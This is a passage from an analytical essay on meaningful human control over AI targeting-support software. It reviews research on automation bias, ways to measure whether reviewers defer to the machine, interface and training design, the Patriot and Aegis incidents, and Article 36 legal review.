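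The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Suppose a family moves into the upper floor of the drone workshop. This must make a difference to the strike, but it doesn't matter whether the software or the analyst notices the family. If the software misses them but the analyst sees washing on the roof, the system as a whole has responded if the analyst stops the strike, but not if the analyst approves it anyway.

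*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the reasons a system responds to must be normative, meaning reasons that really do count for or against an action, not whatever happens to motivate the person in charge. If a commander wants a hundred strikes by evening, software that finds a hundred buildings satisfies that wish but may ignore every reason to spare some of them. The paper adds that a system can track nearby reasons but miss more distant ones. For example, a missile could hit exactly the building the analyst selected, in a town the campaign was meant to protect.

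The second condition is tracing. The outcome must trace back to at least one person who designs or uses the system and who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Fischer and Ravizza give the example of a driver who is too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. In targeting, responsibility might trace back past a hurried analyst to whoever set the schedule, although blame after a wrongful strike raises further questions.

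*Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats tracing as essential however intelligent the system is, and allows it to lead to designers or lawmakers as well as operators. The condition is still quite demanding, because one person must have all the necessary understanding. An engineer may know that the software performs badly in crowded towns but not that anyone plans to use it in one, while the commander knows about the plan but not the weakness. Neither can foresee the mistake, even though together they have all the necessary knowledge.

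Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A weapon that operates within well-chosen limits could satisfy both without a person approving each shot, and putting a person at the end of the process doesn't guarantee that a system meets either.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" without knowing what to put in the software. Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four more practical properties, which they worked out with two civilian examples, automated cars and hiring software. In targeting, the properties would look something like this:

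- **A defined moral domain:** designers specify the morally serious situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them. A nomination tool might accept isolated industrial sites with recent images and refuse buildings on residential streets.
- **Compatible representations:** the people and the machine need adequate and compatible pictures of the task and of each other. If the software labels any building that soldiers have visited as "military", while the analyst takes the word to mean a building now in military use, they will agree on targets for different reasons.
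- **Ability and authority to match responsibility:** nobody should answer for something they could not control. An analyst who answers for a wrong approval needs the means to find the error and the authority to stop the strike.
- **Explicit links to responsible people:** a record connects what the machine did with the people who chose its data, set its thresholds and approved its output, and those people know that they are responsible.

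A contractor could deliver most of the first and last properties, and a tester could check them. The middle two depend much more on the training, staffing and rank structure of the unit that uses the system. The properties also have no numerical thresholds, so a force would still have to decide how recent an image must be or how many minutes an analyst needs.

### Human agency before the final approval

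Bode argues that human agency, roughly the ability to make deliberate choices and act on them, depends on interactions between people and machines throughout a system's life. By the time an analyst sees a target nomination, other people have already made many of the choices that determine what the analyst can do.

In the workshop example, developers chose the pictures that taught the software what a workshop looks like. Buyers accepted a certain rate of false alarms. A commander decided how many nominations each shift should handle, and somebody designed a screen that shows a coloured box more prominently than the date of the image. After a strike, analysts may or may not send the result back to the developers. If these people choose badly, a conscientious analyst will struggle to make up for it in the last few minutes before a strike.

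This view has support outside academic work. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that human-machine interaction could take place at various stages of a weapon's life, and *Responsible by Design*, a commission's report, takes a similar view.

However, a force could use careful work by designers, testers and lawyers to justify a very thin final check. Early decisions can't replace that check where the facts may change, because a designer working two years before a strike cannot know that a clinic will move in a month before it. The life-cycle view seems most useful when it keeps the duties of the person who approves the target and adds duties for the people who determine whether that approval can be meaningful.

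### One analyst and one building

Suppose the software nominates a building near the port as a drone workshop. The screen shows a box around the building, a figure of 90 per cent and three supporting reports. An analyst has four minutes to approve or reject the nomination.

The analyst first needs to know what the 90 per cent refers to. It may only mean that the software found 90 per cent of the workshops in tests, not that a flagged building has a 90 per cent chance of being a workshop. Say the town has 2,000 buildings, ten of them workshops, and the software also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It will then flag nine real workshops and about 40 other buildings, so fewer than one flagged building in five is a workshop. The analyst also needs to know where the testers tried the system and what it tends to confuse with a workshop, but doesn't have to understand the inside of a neural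 network.

Four minutes is too short if a proper check takes eight. A lorry leaving with drones on board could disappear in that time, which might justify a hurried decision. But a brick building will still be there in the afternoon, so the limit probably comes from the staff's own timetable, which they could change. The staff also have to decide what happens when the time runs out. If the nomination goes forward automatically, an analyst who is too busy to finish the check can approve a strike without deciding to.

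On opening the three supporting reports, the analyst finds that they all come from the same drone video and amount to one observation. One is the software's detection, another is a language model's summary of that detection, and the third is a database entry that a colleague made from the video. The article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies warns about this kind of circularity, in which a decision process reinforces its own assumptions. Independent evidence has to be capable of contradicting the machine, such as a fresh image from another sensor or a report from someone who has been inside the building.

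Finally, the analyst has to be able to refuse. The rules may allow it, but if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation to a colonel, most people will learn to refuse only in the worst cases. The same happens if supervisors rate analysts by the number of targets they approve. Refusal can also put others at risk, since drones from a real workshop may kill people at the port, so a commander can fairly ask for reasons. It would be better to ask for the same reasons whether the analyst approves or refuses, and to offer a third option, "not enough information", that sends the nomination back for more evidence.

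If the analyst misreads the figure, runs short of time and has no independent evidence, the arrangement fails the tracking condition, because the presence of a family on the upper floor would not change what happens. The arrangement could still satisfy tracing, because the commander who set the four-minute limit may understand the software well and accept responsibility for the results. Someone would then answer for the strike although no one could have prevented the mistake, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both conditions. The American standard helps less here, because Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply to the software and the AI principles set no minimum time.

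### Would a better machine be enough?

All these standards assume that human judgment is worth keeping, but human judgment in war is often poor. In August 2021 American personnel followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State bomber. The drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error, which hours of observation did not prevent. Malice and exhaustion also contribute to poor judgment. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

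The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could do better than humans because they don't get angry, want revenge or need to shoot first to protect themselves. The White House claims more broadly in its June memorandum that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Suppose staff propose 1,000 buildings for attack, 100 of which are civilian. Human reviewers working alone mistakenly approve 20 of the civilian buildings, while a good machine working alone approves ten. Anyone who insists on human reviewers then has to justify the ten additional mistakes to the people in those buildings.

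One reply appeals to dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argued that a decision to kill should involve a human being who considers the life at stake, because a machine would treat its victim as an object. Many people share this intuition, but artillery shells already kill people whom no one has considered individually, and a person facing an air strike might well prefer better odds of survival to human consideration. The argument also counts against much human review, since an analyst who approves a building as a target in two seconds has not considered the lives of the people inside.

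The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer another reply. They argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. They compare it to a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates. Even if he only attacks lawful targets, most of us would be disturbed to have him in the army. This explains why somebody with moral understanding should decide to use force, but it is less clear that the person has to approve every target. A commander who sends out a reliable machine to protect a town may be acting for excellent reasons, and that would be compatible with the American standard.

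The reply from context seems the most persuasive at present. A machine's good record comes from particular places and conditions, and an enemy has good reason to change them, for instance by moving the workshop into a building that looks like a food bank. Its mistakes can also spread further than one tired analyst's, since the same model may review every building in the country. And no test can produce a straightforward error rate for proportionality, since the law gives no formula for it. However, most of this reply depends on the state of the technology. AI is improving quickly, and if a system proved reliable in new towns against an enemy trying to fool it, much of the argument would lose its force, though the point about proportionality would remain.

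It may also be better to combine the person and the machine than to choose between them. A force could require both to approve a strike, so that each could stop the other's errors. If the two judged independently in the example above, they would both approve only about two of the 100 civilian buildings. But the force would miss more military targets. If each wrongly rejected a tenth of the 900 real ones, the number rejected would rise from 90 to 171, and some of those workshops would go on making drones. Automation bias would also mean fewer civilian lives saved. If the reviewer always agreed with the machine, the number of civilian buildings approved would go back up to ten.

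## Measuring whether operators defer to the machine

A human check on a machine's targets is only useful if the person catches some of the machine's errors. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested how often people catch them, first with pilots and students and more recently with military cadets. Their results vary widely, partly because some tasks are much easier to check than others and partly because the experimenters counted different things.

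### Pilots and students

The early work came from aviation, where computers had begun to diagnose faults as well as fly the aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in airline-type cockpits, with opportunities for errors of omission and commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes similar trials on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the alert display showed a false engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine, contrary to what they later said was the right response. The magazine suggests that both self-doubt and faith in the computer may explain this, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may feel behind and assume that the computer is right.

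*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared students who had an automated aid with students who didn't, to find out whether people would make the same mistakes without a computer. Each of the 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. The aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

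On the six occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six occasions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at about 81 per cent on average when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who made the most errors tended to be those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

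Even so, students with the aid did better overall. They handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this benefit would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong about one time in five, assuming people relied on it just as much. But these figures count all errors equally, and a targeting system could reduce the total number of mistakes while increasing the number that kill civilians.

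Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the students working alone. This is discouraging for any procedure that relies on several people looking at the same recommendation, though the co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems and might have caught more errors without them. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

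### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

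People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, education and other differences. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge learn its limits.

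This account is plausible, but the curve doesn't quite establish it, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The low figure for the most knowledgeable people could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. A more informative result concerns participants who had done badly during practice. About half of the relevant changes they made after an algorithm's advice were improvements if they had little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent if they had a lot. However, the study had few real experts, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

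The participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. If people can't tell the aircraft apart, taking advice from a system that may be able to is hard to call a bias. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, people changed their answers most often for the human analyst. They favoured the AI only when both advisers were described as still in testing.

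### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another online with 423 American adults. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the experimenters had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

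The robot's answers were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible. When it disagreed, the students still reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. In those rounds, the students' final answers were 54 per cent accurate, compared with 72 per cent for their first answers. The online participants' final answers were 41 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for their first answers and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more humanlike robot made only a small difference.

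Whether these people were being unreasonable depends on what they could know. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should give way whenever they disagree with an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, but should never give way to one who is only guessing. Participants could not tell which kind of adviser they had, because nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and they had no second source to consult. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, the correct answer was on the screen and people failed to use it. This is closer to what armed forces worry about when a reviewer approves a target without opening the folder.

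Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. But it shows how readily people give up an uncertain judgment when a machine contradicts it, even when they believe they are practising for decisions about killing. Participants were somewhat less willing to do so when they had first answered "civilian".

### Cadets and officers

All the participants so far were civilians, and soldiers might behave differently. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

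The cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with about 18 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. They were enthusiastic about AI in general but less likely than the civilians to believe it is more accurate than people.

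This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it and other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the two groups still differed after a statistical adjustment for this. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, about 22 years old, and may not behave like a tired captain in the tenth hour of a shift.

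Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the rounds analysed, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. Judging by the number of rounds, that seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

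*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied cadets who had longer to get used to the machine. The 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

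The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. The result is still relevant to judgements of proportionality, where a commander may also look for guidance. Since the human assistant had as much influence as the robot, the result may have more to do with taking advice than with machines. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets would probably have changed their minds anyway.

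*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of more senior officers, conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of an imaginary AI system that varied in nine respects, such as its purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, and rated how far they would trust it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision tested and 0.59 for those with the lowest. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when some human control remained and international rules applied.

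These preferences are sensible, and they suggest that officers don't trust every machine they are given. But a survey measures only trust, not deference, and an officer who answers it thoughtfully may still approve a bad target late at night. Lushenko warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. Skitka's students also relied on an aid even though they rated it less reliable than it was.

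### Experts and language models

Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, so armed forces can't rely on experienced reviewers alone to solve the problem. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

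*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in an experiment in which 57 master's students in computer science assessed advice on cyber threats. They tended to disagree with advice that came from an AI. Knowledge of machine learning made no difference, but students who knew more about security agreed with the advice more often. This may be consistent with the mammogram result, despite the apparent conflict. The advice came from genuine reports by the Dutch national cyber security centre and was presumably mostly sound, so the better-informed students may have agreed because they recognised good advice. Expertise in the subject should make people agree more when the machine is right and less when it is wrong. Knowing how AI works may be less useful to someone deciding whether a building is a drone workshop.

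There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong. Confident, fluent prose could plausibly worsen automation bias more than a coloured box on a map does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. Forming a judgment before seeing the model's advice may help. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a 2026 experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were harder to mislead.

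### What a laboratory can show

The share of wrong advice that people follow ranges from about 8 per cent among the West Point cadets to about 65 per cent among Skitka's students. Automation bias has no single rate, so an armed force can't apply a published figure to its own reviewers. Much of the variation probably comes from how easy it was to check the advice. The cadets had a clear picture and only one task, while Skitka's students could also have checked but were busy steering.

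Skitka's experiment compared people doing the same task with and without the aid, so it is fairly certain that the aid made its users miss events they would otherwise have noticed. Researchers can't learn this from real strikes, because they can't see what the same reviewer would have decided without the software.

It is much less clear whether people would defer more or less in a real war. Knowing that a family may die gives someone a reason to look again, and no survey can reproduce that. But fear, noise and lack of sleep make people more likely to defer. The pilots and radiologists were at least professionals doing familiar work, and they still deferred to the machine, though they too knew they were in an experiment.

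The machines' high error rates may be a more serious limitation. The robot in the drone experiment was no better than chance, and nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. A system in service should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If this holds in targeting, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors as the system improves. The number of wrong approvals could still fall, since there would be fewer errors to miss.

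None of these experiments tested currently serving targeting staff on the systems they use. A commander who wants to know whether a unit defers to its software will have to measure it in that unit.

### Measuring deference in a working unit

The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine is the easiest measure to collect, but it is almost useless for detecting deference. Suppose two teams review the same 1,000 machine recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

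| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Agreement with the machine | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong targets as a share of approvals | 1.1% | 5.3% |

Team B is worse than having no reviewers at all. It threw out only good targets, which slightly raised the error rate above the 5 per cent the machine would have had alone. An inspector who counted only the overrides would rate the teams equally, because each overruled the machine 50 times.

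The useful figure is the share of wrong recommendations that a team rejects, which might be called its catch rate. Team A's is 80 per cent and Team B's is zero. The share of right recommendations rejected also matters, because a team could achieve a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Team A rejected about 1 per cent of the right ones. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) makes the same point about organisations in general, that people's reliance should change with the quality of the advice and that high trust is not a goal in itself.

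Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. The most direct method is to plant errors in an exercise. Staff could mix 50 false nominations into a list of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject. The reviewers should not know which ones are false, and each folder must contain enough evidence to expose the error, or the test will only measure luck. Doing this during real operations would be risky, because a planted target that reviewers fail to reject could be struck. Replaying old cases whose outcome is known would be safer.

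A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. If a team catches eight out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent. If it catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 67 to 89 per cent. But too many errors in one list would make reviewers wary, so a unit may have to spread the test over several weeks.

The other method is to use assessments made after a strike, which may show that a "workshop" was a food bank. These are the only evidence about errors that nobody thought to plant, but they cover mainly the targets that reviewers approved. If reviewers rejected a building, probably nobody checks whether they were right, so the unit learns about some of its wrong approvals but can't work out its catch rate. A partial solution is to have a second team review a random sample of approved and rejected nominations without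 seeing the machine's recommendations. That team will make mistakes too, but they should at least not be copied from the machine.

The time reviewers spend on each target is easier to measure than the catch rate, but it can mislead commanders. A two-second approval is good evidence that the reviewer did not open the target's folder. However, a reviewer can also look at a screen for five minutes without questioning what it shows. Asking reviewers how sure they feel is no better. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The unit should therefore measure its catch rate late in a shift and at full workload as well as on a quiet morning.

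All this measures errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, staff would have to plant problems that the software does not flag, such as the letter about the clinic next door, and count how many reviewers notice them.

A low catch rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the machine, because they may be unable to recognise the errors. Skitka's comparison can distinguish the two by having one group of reviewers judge a set of cases with the machine's recommendation and a similar group judge the same cases without it. If the unaided group rejects 45 of the 50 wrong targets and the aided group only 20, the aided reviewers are probably deferring. If both groups reject 20, the problem is the evidence or the reviewers' skill, and warning them about automation bias won't help much.

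## Designing, training and testing before a system is used

If reviewers miss most of a machine's errors, an armed force can change what appears on their screens, how they train and how they divide the work. It can also refuse to put the system into service. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is fielded, so certification should come before the contract. Early action is certainly cheaper, but ARI probably underestimates what a force can change afterwards, since the US Army and Navy have run very similar air-defence systems in quite different ways.

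### Sources and dates on the screen

The simplest improvement is to show where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is. If the screen had grouped the analyst's three reports on the drone workshop under the one video they came from, their common origin would have been obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), similarly recommends that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, project teams should identify other sources of information and their origins to understand how much the AI influences the decision.

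The date of a record can matter just as much. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis according to which the school at Minab was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A record made before then could have been accurate at the time and badly wrong by 2026. Showing the date the information was collected might prompt someone to check it again. Many databases instead show when an entry was last saved, so if a clerk copied a ten-year-old building record into a new system yesterday, the screen may show yesterday's date.

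Extra labels also take time to read. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from HFES, a professional society for human-factors specialists, cites a National Academies study which found that automation often leaves people with a poor understanding of the system and a heavy workload. Designers should probably display most prominently whatever could change the decision, such as an old image or a missing collateral check.

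### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. About nine in ten nominations marked 90 per cent should turn out to be real targets.

The best-known failure comes from an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which Patrick Tucker described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021). According to Major General Daniel Simpson, developers trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. These figures are rough and come from Simpson's spoken account, and no published test supports them. On these figures, a reviewer who trusted the program's reported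 confidence would expect ten errors in every 100 detections, when there were really about 75.

Testers can improve calibration by comparing a system's stated confidence with its actual results and adjusting the confidence figures. But a good average can hide a bad result in one setting. Suppose a system gives 600 nominations a confidence of 90 per cent, and is correct on 495 of the 500 in open desert and 45 of the 100 in a town. Overall it is right 540 times out of 600, which matches its stated confidence. But a reviewer working on the town would see "90 per cent" beside nominations that are correct only 45 per cent of the time.

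Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each sensor, type of terrain and type of target, and the software should give no confidence figure for conditions they have not tested. JSP 936 requires teams to define the conditions a system is meant for and to show that it responds suitably to "reasonably expected inputs" outside them. This requirement would have helped the Air Force program only if someone had expected the change of angle.

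### Explanations, and judging before the machine does

When software explains its answer, the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

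A targeting system could easily have the same problem. If it highlights the vans that visit a building every morning as evidence of a drone workshop, the explanation is true, but vans also visit food banks. The reviewer would learn more from evidence that distinguishes the two, such as no sign of drones, and from a list of what the system could not check.

A reviewer could instead record a judgment before seeing the machine's. As the last section mentioned, this made trainee teachers harder to mislead. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that made people stop and think, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an armed force that chooses software based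 on users' preferences may choose a less effective design.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also produce algorithm aversion. Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to.

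In targeting, if reviewers receive only buildings that the software has flagged, they know it flagged each one before they open the file, even if the confidence figure is hidden. To prevent this, staff would have to mix in buildings that the software had not flagged, perhaps one in five, and reviewers would spend part of each shift on them.

### Patriot and Aegis

Orders and training can matter as much as the design of the display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot missile batteries with the Navy's Aegis system for warships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a threat and fire on it automatically unless a person intervenes.

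The Army preferred to let Patriot operate automatically, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Crews trained through rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them more reason to trust it. The Navy relied more on its sailors, several of whom help identify each radar track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

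During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared it to recognise false alarms.

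In some of these incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification, so requiring human approval did not prevent the deaths. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including the operating philosophy, the displays and the software.

The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The crew failed to use the machine's correct data, so this was not automation bias.

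Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's policies can build in a bias towards the machine or the human, and that either can end badly. The Patriot evidence supports this fairly well, because the guidance came before the accidents and encouraged the behaviour that contributed to them. The Aegis evidence is weaker because the 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so the Navy's caution may partly have been a reaction to it. The two services also faced different threats, and a few accidents can't show which approach was safer overall.

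*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running so long that it could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Better contact with the crews would have corrected that assumption.

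The study applies the same argument to the Vincennes and to the 2003 Patriot accidents. The ship's displays partly support this argument. The captain's large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so he had to rely on spoken reports or turn to a small display. Better training might have helped a frightened crew use that display, but showing altitude on the large screens would have made the mistake easier to catch.

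Training may also have a natural limit. Hawley (2017) draws in *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on air defence. He argues that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and intervening at the right moment, which is the job left to them when the system operates automatically.

### Preparing the reviewers

Showing people the machine's failures seems to work better than warning them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the aid give wrong advice during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although they still did not check everything they should have. JSP 936 similarly calls for training that includes unusual cases and practice in working without the AI, so that users learn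 when to trust it.

This kind of training prepares people mainly for the failures they have seen. A reviewer who has learned that the software confuses food banks with workshops will look out for food banks, but may still approve a bakery that the software has misidentified in the same way. The list of known failures also goes out of date whenever the developers change the model.

Planted errors, which the last section recommended for measuring deference, can also keep reviewers alert. People often miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers of a targeting system that is nearly always right face the same difficulty,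 because its errors are rare.

Airports deal with this by using scanners that insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and reveal the insertion as soon as the screener responds. A targeting unit could use planted nominations in a short drill at the start of each shift, separate from the live list. The plants would need to be as hard to detect as real errors, and staff would have to keep changing them. Otherwise reviewers would learn to recognise the plants without getting better at finding real errors.

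A second reviewer is a more expensive safeguard. If a tired reviewer misses 60 per cent of errors, an equally tired colleague who judged independently would miss 60 per cent of those, leaving 36 per cent of the original errors. But Skitka's pairs of students, who saw the same recommendations, made about as many errors as students working alone. To get the benefit, a unit would have to give the second reviewer the evidence without the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

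Even then, it may not be the best use of the second person. In the earlier example, a reviewer had time to properly check only 75 of the day's 120 nominations. Two people could check the same 75 twice, or divide the list and check all 120 once. Dividing the list is better if a proper check catches nearly every error. Double checking makes more sense where careful reviewers still make mistakes, for instance with buildings that have both civilian and military uses.

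### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that is studying, developing, buying or adopting one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Whether this includes decision support is disputed. The words "means or method" are broad, and software that proposes whom to attack may affect civilians more than a new type of bomb would. But maps and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and no government could put all of them through a weapons review. It might be sensible to review only software that nominates specific targets or estimates civilian harm. The Australian Department of Defence requires its staff to seek legal advice as early as possible about AI "in a weapon system", to establish whether a review is necessary and at what stages. That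 wording leaves it unclear whether the requirement covers a separate targeting platform.

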